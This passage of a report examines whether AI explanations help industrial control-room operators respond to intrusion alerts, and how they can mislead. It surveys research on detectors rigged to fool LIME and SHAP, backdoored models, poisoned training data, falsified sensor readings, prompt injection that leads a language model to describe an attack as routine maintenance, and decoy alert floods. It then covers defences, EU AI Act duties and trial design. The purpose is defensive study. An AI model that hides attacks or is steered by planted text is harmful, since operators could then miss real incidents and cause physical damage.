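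Two other meta-analyses compare people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered more than 100 experiments and found that the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract their results. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

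In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance more in studies where the AI gave explanations. That finding compares experiments with different tasks and systems, and the baseline is people working without AI. It is therefore weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's comparison, in which both groups had AI advice.

Feedback may explain some of the mixed results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people also got feedback, the pair tended to do better, by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none varied it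 experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Control rooms may well resemble the studies without feedback, since an analyst who dismisses an alert may never find out whether it was real.

### When a faster response is a bad sign

An explanation can shorten the average response either by making checks quicker or by leading people to skip them. Suppose an analyst handles 100 alerts, checks 80 of them for 60 seconds each and accepts the other 20 after 10 seconds each. The average response takes 50 seconds. The detector is wrong on 30 of the 100 alerts, with the same error rate among checked and unchecked alerts, and a check catches a wrong verdict 80% of the time.

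| | Alerts checked | Time per check | Average time per alert | Wrong verdicts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 60 s | 50 s | 19 of 30 |
| Explanation makes checks quicker | 80 | 35 s | 30 s | 19 of 30 |
| Explanation replaces checks | 40 | 60 s | 30 s | 10 of 30 |

Both explanations make the analyst 40% faster, but the second one halves the number of mistakes caught. A stopwatch can't tell them apart.

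In the puzzle experiment, real people sped up in the harmful way. When they saw the advice first, the countdown cut their average time from 76 seconds to 41 and raised their over-reliance from 41% to 59%, while their average score fell by only 0.03. Time and score alone would have shown a large gain in speed for a small drop in score. Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who over-relied more answered faster. They describe this correlation as significant under time pressure, but the value they give, −0.04, is far too small to be significant in a group of 136, so one of those figures must be wrong.

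The same doubt applies to ExTriage's 8.2 seconds per alert and to the early actions in the simulated formaldehyde plant, where people with AI support also knew less about what the plant was doing. Neither result shows how often people accepted wrong advice.

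## Can an attacker make an explanation misleading?

The explanations described so far misled people by accident, but an attacker could also mislead them on purpose. Researchers have done this repeatedly in laboratory tests, usually by controlling the detector or the explanation software. Altering only the data that a finished detector receives has changed its explanations much less reliably. In a plant, though, an attacker may not need to change the explanations, because a false sensor reading can produce an accurate explanation of something that isn't happening.

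| What the attacker controls | What the operator would see | Likely effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector, its supplier or the explanation software | An ordinary-looking explanation that omits the real reason | People check the wrong thing, or approve a detector they should reject |
| The training data | No alert, or an alert that names other components | The response starts late |
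| Live readings or network traffic | An accurate explanation of false data | The operator acts promptly, but on the wrong problem |
| Text that a language model reads | A fluent summary that blames something harmless | Someone dismisses a real alert |

### Dishonest detectors

SHAP and LIME explain an alert by feeding the detector altered copies of it. Some of these copies describe impossible states, so software can often tell them from real data. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a detector that judges real data by one rule and altered copies by another, harmless rule. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule.

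*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed on criminal-justice and credit data that an attacker can make explanations misleading. The paper assumes that the attacker supplies the model and that customers and regulators can query it but can't look inside. The original models judged people only by race or gender. The disguised versions removed that input from the top of LIME's ranking of inputs in 91–100% of test cases and from the top of SHAP's in 67–100%. The versions built to deceive LIME reproduced the original decision every time, but those built to deceive SHAP did so in only 75–91% of cases.

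*Deceiving Post-hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection*, by Senevirathna, Siniarski and colleagues, applies the idea to network detectors that companies buy from outside suppliers. A supplier might want to disadvantage a competitor's traffic or keep a way into the customer's network, and a disgruntled employee could do the same. In a test on a standard set of recorded traffic, the attack made the explanation give less weight to the network service being used, and an unrelated input took its place. The researchers also simulated the attack on data from a 5G network.

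An analyst who saw a misleading explanation might investigate the wrong connection and lose a few minutes. The greater danger is that a utility relying on explanations to vet a detector before buying it could approve one that ignores a particular kind of remote access. The utility would then have no warning when an intruder used that access.

*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) tested six published attacks using data on phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent shopping sites. Four of the attacks required some control over the model, its training samples or the explanation software, and all four could hide an important input. On the intrusion data, one of these four cut the LIME importance score for failed logins from 0.35 to 0.14, which moved failed logins from first place to third. The attack also lowered the detector's F1 score from 82 to 77, which a careful buyer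 might notice.

Another of the four changed only the background data that SHAP uses as "typical values". Whoever sets up the explanation software could do this, including a contractor with no access to the detector. The change had a consistent effect on two versions of SHAP and a more erratic effect on two others.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular mark. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) put one into a detector of malicious Android apps, assuming the attacker controls its training. The detector judged every marked malicious app harmless. The explanation's top ten features matched the researchers' chosen list of ordinary features 99.9% of the time. On unmarked apps, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.679 to 0.672, so a routine acceptance test would probably not have caught the backdoor.

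With this kind of backdoor, nobody would receive an alert. An analyst would see the explanation only when looking into the case for some other reason, and the explanation would support closing the case.

An intruder who has reached the alert server may not need any of these methods. The survey *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (2022) warns that attackers may simply add, delete or modify explanations.

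### Attack data in the training set

If recordings of normal operation contain an attack, a detector trained on them learns to treat the attack as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* by adding attack records to the SWaT training data of 11 detectors. The added records equalled 1–10% of the normal training data. For most of the detectors, 1% was about 2,800 records, or 46 minutes of data.

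With 1% of the training data contaminated, the F1 score of an autoencoder that works on sequences of readings fell from 0.88 to 0.44. The scores of three detectors that compare new readings with their nearest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. The scores of four simpler detectors never fell by more than 0.07, even at 10% contamination. But these four performed worse to begin with, missing 29–42% of attack records when their training data were clean.

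The researchers kept the data for setting alert thresholds clean, but an attacker with access to a plant's archive might tamper with it. On the other hand, they gave the attacker a ready supply of recorded attacks.

Contaminated training data would probably affect explanations too, though Ozbek and colleagues did not test this. In the earlier autoencoder example, the model predicted a tank level of 0.6 when the reading was 0.2, so the level accounted for 94% of the alert score. If the training data had included similar attacks, the model might have predicted 0.3 instead. The level's squared error would then fall from 0.16 to 0.01, the same as the flow sensor's. The total score would drop from 0.17 to 0.02, which might be too low to trigger an alert. If an alert did occur, the explanation would attribute half the score to each sensor.

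Each time engineers retrain a detector to keep up with changes in the plant, attack data have another opportunity to get in.

### False data and accurate explanations

Mia and Pritom's other two attacks needed no access to the model's internals. They altered an input slightly to change its explanation but not the verdict. One failed completely on three of the four datasets, including the intrusion data, and succeeded on 8% of samples from the fourth. The other barely changed the order of the inputs in the explanation. Both produced unrealistic values, such as fractions for quantities that must be whole numbers.

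These failures don't prove that such attacks are impractical. The inventors of the first attack had reported success rates of at least 97.5% on malware data but published no code. Mia and Pritom therefore had to rebuild it from the description, and a better version might succeed more often.

Attacks that change a detector's verdict can also disturb its explanation. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* tested two standard methods of altering traffic data so that a detector misclassifies them. At one setting, the attacks succeeded 64% and 75% of the time. After the researchers corrected the altered records to obey network protocol rules, these rates fell to 52% and 59%. LIME ranked an altered input first only 6% of the time, and the protocol-aware version 15% of the time. An analyst who used these explanations to find the tampering would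 usually have started with an input the attack had not changed.

In a plant, an attacker can mislead the operator by falsifying the data, without tampering with the explanation itself. Saman Zonouz's power systems security lab has shown in several studies that false or manipulated data can trick AI systems, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026). Attackers may need to falsify only some readings. Ozbek and colleagues cite work by Zizzo and colleagues in which controlling a subset of the variables was enough to manipulate a detector. They also cite Erba and colleagues' finding that realistic manipulation has to respect the physics of the process, which makes it harder than altering an image or a spreadsheet.

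Suppose a pump is filling a tank that is already 90% full. An attacker has falsified the pump's status and the inflow reading, so the screen shows the pump off and no water coming in. The level sensor correctly reads 0.9, but an autoencoder predicts a level of 0.5 from the other two readings. The squared error for the level is 0.16, and we can assume an error of 0.01 for each false reading because the two agree with each other. The explanation therefore attributes 89% of the anomaly score to the level sensor.

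That explanation is faithful, since the detector did raise the alert because the level disagreed with all the other readings. But the operator may conclude that the level sensor has failed and call an instrument technician while the tank overflows. The attacker controls this error, unlike the ordinary localisation errors described earlier. A better attribution method would not prevent it, because the detector cannot determine which readings are true.

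An attacker can also falsify logs in an office network, but the consequences are usually easier to contain. Copying files or creating an account tends to leave traces in several systems, and an analyst who isolates the wrong laptop can reconnect it. In a plant, the sensors may be the operator's only view of the physical process. Automatic controllers may also act on the same false readings, so the process can become more dangerous while people investigate. If the operator then makes the wrong change, it may damage a pump or spill chemicals, and restoring a backup won't undo that.

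### Text that a language model reads

A language model can mistake text in its source material for an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. Security data contain a lot of text that outsiders choose, such as user names, file names and email subject lines. A model that reads this text while explaining an alert could describe an attack as routine maintenance. The operator would see a clear, confidently worded summary and have little reason to call anyone.

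The designs described earlier differ in how exposed they are to attackers. Kong and Youssef's model reads industrial network messages, which an intruder may be able to send. Dutta's AXIS searches a library of documents, so anyone who can edit the library can influence its explanations. Klymenko's language model receives only the decision and evidence of fixed detectors, which gives an attacker much less room to plant text. But it would still repeat false sensor readings, and the program that checks its output would accept them because they appear in the evidence.

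None of the studies cited here tested planted text against a system that explains alerts, so there is no success rate to report. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) covers a related attack where the language model itself has a backdoor. When one trigger word appeared in the input, the average clarity score of the model's explanations fell from 4.07 to 2.16, and their average relevance score fell from 4.48 to 2.01. A reader might have noticed that something was wrong, but this backdoor targeted the model's answers, not its explanations. Noppel and colleagues targeted both in their malware detector, and its explanations looked normal.

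### Decoy alerts

An attacker can also leave every explanation intact but deprive operators of the time to read the important one. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes an attacker who triggers many decoy alerts to hide a real attack among them. The name comes from denial-of-service attacks, but the decoys overwhelm a person's attention instead of a computer.

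Their mathematical model assumes that each new alert interrupts the operator's inspection of the previous one, and that the operator can judge an alert correctly only after enough uninterrupted time. As a remedy, the software highlights only every m-th alert and makes the others inconspicuous. This gives the operator more time for each highlighted alert, but the operator never inspects the rest.

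If alerts arrive at random at an average rate β, and an inspection takes time τ, the chance of judging a highlighted alert correctly is

P = a × Σ e^(−βτ) (βτ)ⁿ / n!,

where the sum runs from n = 0 to m − 1, and a is the operator's accuracy when there is enough time. Huang and Zhu's example has 60% decoys, and an operator with enough time recognises all the decoys and 90% of the real attacks. That makes a = 0.96.

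The table applies their formula to an invented case in which each inspection takes 60 seconds. Decoys raise the arrival rate from one alert a minute to three. For simplicity, the mix of decoys and real attacks stays the same.

| Alerts highlighted | One a minute: highlighted alerts judged correctly | One a minute: all alerts judged correctly | Three a minute: highlighted alerts judged correctly | Three a minute: all alerts judged correctly |
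|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 35% | 35% | 5% | 5% |
| Every 2nd | 71% | 35% | 19% | 10% |
| Every 3rd | 88% | 29% | 41% | 14% |
| Every 5th | 96% | 19% | 78% | 16% |
| Every 10th | 96% | 10% | 96% | 10% |

During the flood, an operator who ignores four alerts out of five makes about three times as many correct judgements as one who tries to inspect them all. Beyond that point, ignoring more alerts does more harm than good. Huang and Zhu found a similar trade-off when they added penalties, but only if the penalty for leaving an alert uninspected was about as large as the reward for a correct judgement. If the penalty was far larger, a quick look at every alert was better.

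In the model, explanations could also help or hurt during a flood of alerts by changing how long each inspection takes. At three alerts a minute, an explanation that cut inspection time from 60 seconds to 40 would raise the share of alerts judged correctly from 5% to 13%, without any highlighting. One that added 20 seconds of reading would lower it to 2%.

Huang and Zhu tested the model only with numerical calculations and simulated alerts, using arrival rates, inspection times and accuracies they chose themselves. No human operators took part. Real operators may return to an interrupted alert, recognise a group of similar decoys at a glance or ask a colleague for help. Highlighting alerts at fixed intervals would ignore how serious each one is. If the software highlighted every fifth alert, a real attack would have only a one-in-five chance of getting any attention.

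### Has a manipulated explanation deceived an operator?

None of the studies cited here tested whether a manipulated explanation deceives control-room operators or measured how much it would slow them down. The attack studies measured changes in the software's output, such as whether an input left the top of a list. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) sets out a framework for attacks in which a person assesses the input, the verdict and the explanation, intended as a basis for more realistic studies.

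Deception is still a reasonable concern, because honest explanations have led people to accept wrong verdicts in experiments. But an operator who knows the plant might reject a manipulated explanation that would convince a computer scientist. Someone would have to test this with operators, ideally by mixing some manipulated explanations in with many honest ones, and record their decisions and response times.

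### Defences and their limits

One defence is to compare explanations from several methods. Noppel and colleagues found that a model trained to deceive one method generally did not deceive others. Slack and colleagues' models for deceiving LIME did not work against SHAP, although their models for deceiving SHAP sometimes worked against LIME. Noppel and colleagues think an attacker could train a model to deceive several methods at once, but they did not try this. Mia and Pritom also report that one attack on a version of SHAP gave similar results with another version and with LIME.

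Comparing explanations would also raise many false alarms, because methods disagree even when nobody is attacking them. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing*, the average correlation between two explanations' rankings was only 0.26–0.31, though many of these pairs explained different detectors. A control room might learn more by recording how much its methods normally disagree and investigating sudden changes than by treating every disagreement as a sign of tampering.

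Buyers can also check whether a detector responds to altered data in a suspicious way. Senevirathna and colleagues propose giving it real and altered data separately and measuring the difference between the two sets of outputs. They report that this identified an affected model with very high confidence, but they had not yet developed a way to choose the threshold for judging a detector deceptive.

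*Protocol-Aware Auditing* instead keeps the explanation software from testing the detector on impossible states. It proves that if every altered copy obeys a set of rules, any two detectors that respond identically to all rule-abiding inputs will get the same explanation. A dishonest supplier then gains nothing from a detector that behaves differently on impossible inputs. But a copy can obey all the rules and still look unlike real traffic. The paper also leaves attackers who adapt to this defence for later work.

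The same weakness affects faithfulness tests that replace inputs with baseline values, such as the one by Kalakoti and colleagues. A rigged detector might recognise those replacements too, and a misleading explanation could then score well.

The safest design limits what a language model may read. The model could receive only numbers and fixed labels from the detector, while any text from outside appears separately on the screen as a quotation. The model should also have no power to close an alert or change the process. However, analysts want explanations to draw on logs and past incidents, which may contain planted text. A utility could let the model read more sources for later investigations than for live alerts.

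None of these measures helps when the explanation is accurate but the sensor readings behind it are false. As in the formaldehyde plant example, the operator needs evidence from outside the compromised system. A sensor with its own wiring and display could provide it, but two sensors that report through the same compromised controller aren't independent, even if they come from different manufacturers.

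Independent checks take time. If the tank has room for another 20 cubic metres and fills at one cubic metre a minute, it will overflow in 20 minutes. If a field operator needs six minutes to read the gauge, that leaves 14 minutes to act. With room for only four cubic metres, the tank would overflow before anyone had read the gauge. The operator would then need a rehearsed action that is safe whether or not the readings are true, such as closing the inlet valve by hand, if the rest of the plant can tolerate it.

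Zonouz argues for aiming to build a grid that keeps operating safely even if an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it, rather than an AI system that can never fail. For a plant, that means keeping safety trips and manual controls independent of the detector, so that an operator can't disable them by following a false explanation.

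## What do the rules require, and how could a utility test explanations before using them?

The law gives a utility little help in deciding whether to show explanations to its operators. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't treat most intrusion detectors as high-risk, and the most detailed official guidance is voluntary. Neither includes a test of how quickly people respond to an alert, so a utility would have to run its own trial to find out.

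### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't on that list, although AI safety components in their machinery may fall under separate rules.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and describe any features that help explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system. Article 26 requires the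 organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

None of these articles requires an explanation with every alert or sets a minimum localisation accuracy. A clear display of conflicting readings might satisfy them better than a SHAP chart that operators misread. The Act gives people affected by some AI-based decisions a right to an explanation, but that right does not cover critical infrastructure systems.

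The high-risk duties don't yet apply to critical infrastructure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption covers later units of the same model, so a private utility could install a detector in 2029 without these duties applying if the vendor had sold the first unit before the deadline and hadn't significantly changed the design.

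Providers and users of AI systems at every risk level must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Teaching operators that an important input isn't necessarily a cause would be a sensible measure.

### Is an intrusion detector high-risk?

A detector that only monitors network traffic is probably not high-risk. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, part of the Act's introduction as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, does not count components intended solely for cybersecurity as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the matching example of a system that looks for threats in a grid's communication networks, alerts security staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid.

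Detectors that monitor the physical process are harder to classify because an alert about suspicious readings could fit either of two descriptions on the Commission's page. The page lists anomaly detection in grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies and the system only enriches the operator's decisions.

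The page also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage, partly because a wrong warning doesn't itself create an outage. But a false warning could lead to one if an operator responded by switching off a line. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people in a hurry often followed the AI's inferior or wrong recommendations.

The 2026 amendment defines a safety function by the provider's intended purpose, so a vendor's description of its product matters. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the vendor calls it. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the user must be an officially designated "critical entity". The same detector could then be high-risk at one water company but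 not at another.

These interpretations may change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Official advice on explanations

The most relevant advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine government agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It covers AI in systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It warns that a lack of explainability can lengthen recovery because staff find it harder to diagnose and correct the AI's errors. It cites no experiment for this, and the warning concerns recovery time rather than response time.

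The agencies suggest that operators ask for clear documentation with AI outputs, showing how the system reached them. But they describe explanation tools as designed to help developers, and say it is an open question whether these tools are adequate for industrial settings. The experiments described earlier support that caution.

Some of their other advice may help operators more than an attribution would. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, which could expose a falsified reading. They also advise utilities to compare the numbers of false positives and real events and, in their contracts, to require vendors to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice and to keep control over switching AI features off.

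The guidance calls for thorough testing, first away from the live plant, but gives no method for testing explanations. Its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, measures success by downtime, maintenance costs and equipment effectiveness. The example also calls for false alarms to be rare and to come with context, but doesn't measure what operators do with them.

| Text | Status | What it asks | Time limit |
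|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Binding on high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 | Output that people can interpret and override | None for responding to an alert |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding now | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | None |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Explanations on request, independent checks, testing | None |
| NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard | Binding on North American grid operators | Regular assessments and action when the grid crosses a limit | At most 30 minutes for the most critical breaches |

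An operator could meet NERC's limit without using an explanation, or miss it after reading an excellent one.

### Four conditions on a simulator

To find out whether explanations help, a utility could ask trained operators to handle simulated incidents on a model of their own plant. Each operator would work under four conditions:

- **No AI.** The screen shows only the usual alarms and readings.
- **Advice alone.** The detector's alert appears with a recommended action.
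- **Advice with a real explanation.** The screen adds the explanation that the utility plans to install, in the version meant for operators.
- **Advice with an uninformative explanation.** The added text has the same length and layout but is true of every alert, such as "The readings differed from normal operation by more than the permitted amount."

The last three conditions must give the same alert and advice at the same moment. Otherwise an early warning could account for the difference, as it may have done in the formaldehyde plant experiment.

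Comparing the first two conditions shows the combined effect of the alert and the recommendation. The utility would need a fifth condition, with an alert and no advice, to separate them. Comparing advice alone with the real explanation shows what the explanation adds, including the time it takes to read. The uninformative explanation helps show whether the information in the real one causes that effect. If both explanations make operators 20% faster than advice alone, the information probably isn't the cause. Operators may be more willing to act when they see what looks like a reason.

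### Wrong alerts and wrong explanations

A trial with only correct alerts would reward operators for accepting everything. Suppose instead that each operator handles eight incidents in each condition:

| Incident | Number | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack, and the explanation names the attacked component | 3 | Follow the advice |
| Real attack, but the explanation names another component | 2 | Follow the advice despite the explanation |
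| Harmless event that triggers a false alert with wrong advice | 3 | Check, then leave the process running |

Operators would handle the same kinds of attack and false alert in the conditions without a real explanation. The wrong explanations could come from the detector's failures in testing or from an attack that falsifies a reading. For false alerts, the utility should show the explanation its software actually produces, to learn whether operators can use it to spot the mistake.

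At eight minutes each, the 32 incidents would take a little over four hours, so two half-days would be more realistic than one sitting. The incidents must also differ from one another and rotate between conditions, so that neither practice nor an easier set of incidents favours one type of explanation.

Even this mix has a far smaller share of false alerts than a working plant. If 98% of alerts were false, an operator would have to handle 250 to see five real attacks. Operators in the trial will therefore be more likely to believe an alert than they would be on a normal shift. The utility can tell them that the system makes mistakes without saying how many.

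### When to start and stop the clock

The clock should start when the detector raises its alert, even in the no-AI condition, where the operator can't see the alert. It should stop at the first correct action, which experienced engineers define in advance for each incident. If the correct response begins with asking a field operator to read a gauge, the trial should record both that request and the later change to the process. It should also record when the operator acknowledges the alert and opens the explanation, to show which stage of the response became faster or slower.

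A utility should count errors separately, including when operators accept a false alert, abandon correct advice because of a wrong explanation, or make a change that leaves the process less safe. For false alerts, it should measure how long operators take to dismiss them correctly.

Some operators will never take the correct action, and leaving them out can reverse the result. Suppose ten operators without an explanation all respond correctly in 100 seconds. With an explanation, seven respond in 80 seconds and three are still stuck when the simulator stops at 300. The average among those who finished is 80 seconds, an apparent gain of 20%. If the three others count as 300 seconds, the average is

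(7 × 80 + 3 × 300) / 10 = 146 seconds.

The utility should report how many operators finished before the deadline. It should also use survival analysis, a statistical method that can include times known only to be longer than 300 seconds.

To measure situation awareness, the trainer could pause the simulator after some responses and ask the operator which tank will reach its limit first, or which reading they would check next. The questions should cover things the explanation doesn't mention. A questionnaire alone could miss a loss of awareness, as it did in the formaldehyde plant experiment.

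### How many operators the trial needs

A utility might decide that explanations are worth installing if they cut the time to a correct action by 20%. The usual calculation uses the logarithms of response times, because the times have a long tail of slow cases and because a 20% cut is the same size on a log scale whatever the starting time. That size is d = ln 0.8 = −0.223. If the standard deviation of the log times is σ = 0.6 and the typical time is 100 seconds, about two-thirds of operators would take between 55 and 182 seconds.

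For two separate groups, the number needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 113.5,

or 114 after rounding up. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the cut if it is real.

If the same people work under both conditions, each person's usual speed largely cancels out. With a correlation of r between their log times in the two conditions, the total is

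N = 113.5 × (1 − r),

which comes to 35 people when r = 0.7. Both formulas assume roughly bell-shaped log times, an equal spread in both conditions, a single comparison and no unfinished cases. The second also assumes that what people learn in one condition doesn't affect the next. That is questionable here, because an explanation might teach operators which sensors to check.

| Assumptions | Separate groups, people in each | Same people, total |
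|---|---|---|
| 20% cut, σ = 0.6, r = 0.7 | 114 | 35 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 114 | 57 |
| Standard deviation of 0.8 | 202 | 61 |
| 10% cut | 510 | 153 |
| 30% cut | 45 | 14 |

Published times suggest that 0.6 is a reasonable starting point, but it is far from certain. If times follow the usual skewed pattern (a log-normal distribution), the ContextBuddy results imply values of 0.59 and 0.68. Response times in the second formaldehyde scenario imply 0.28 without AI and 0.89 with it. The correlation of 0.7 is more of a guess. Averaging each operator's times over several attacks should raise it. A small pilot would give better estimates of both numbers.

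A test with four separate groups would need 456 operators, which is unrealistic for almost any utility. If every operator works under all four conditions, 35 are enough for one comparison, and 46 are enough for three comparisons with a correspondingly stricter significance threshold. Allowing roughly for a fifth of the cases that might go unfinished raises the number to 58. Sixty operators would allow 15 for each of four orders of the conditions, arranged so that every condition follows every other equally often.

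A test in a control room with only 20 operators could reliably detect a reduction in response time of about 25%, if it made only one comparison and the operators finished every case. Utilities with similar plants could pool their results to look for a smaller reduction.

### How existing studies compare

The table shows the smallest cut in time that each earlier experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, under the same assumptions (σ = 0.6 and r = 0.7).

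| Study | People compared | Smallest cut reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mietkiewicz and colleagues, formaldehyde plant | 21 in each of two groups | 40% |
| Singh and colleagues, ContextBuddy | 13, same people | 30% |
| Rajhans, explanation styles | 24, same people | 23% |
| Dutta and colleagues (2025), spacecraft faults | 30, same people | 21% |
| Weerts and colleagues, second experiment | 57, same people | 16% |

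Most of these studies could easily have missed a useful saving. Small studies can also exaggerate the savings they do find, because only a large difference reaches statistical significance. ContextBuddy's 24% cut is smaller than its study could reliably detect with 13 participants, so a repeat study might well find a smaller cut.

Checking that explanations don't increase over-reliance takes more data than measuring speed, so a trial could show the effect on speed clearly and still leave real doubt about safety. Sixty operators with three false alerts each would produce 180 responses per condition. If operators accept about half of the false alerts and their responses are treated as independent, that is enough to rule out a rise of roughly 13 percentage points in the acceptance rate. Ruling out a rise of five points would take about 1,240 responses per condition.

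For that reason, the utility should decide before the trial how large a rise in accepted false alerts it would tolerate for a faster response. It could then try other designs on the simulator, such as asking operators for their own judgement before showing the advice. If the results are good enough to go live, the utility could use the logs that CISA recommends keeping, with timestamps, inputs and outputs, to check whether operators still respond faster once most alerts are false. It should run a new trial after any major change to the detector or its explanations, since operators may have learned to rely on patterns that no longer hold.
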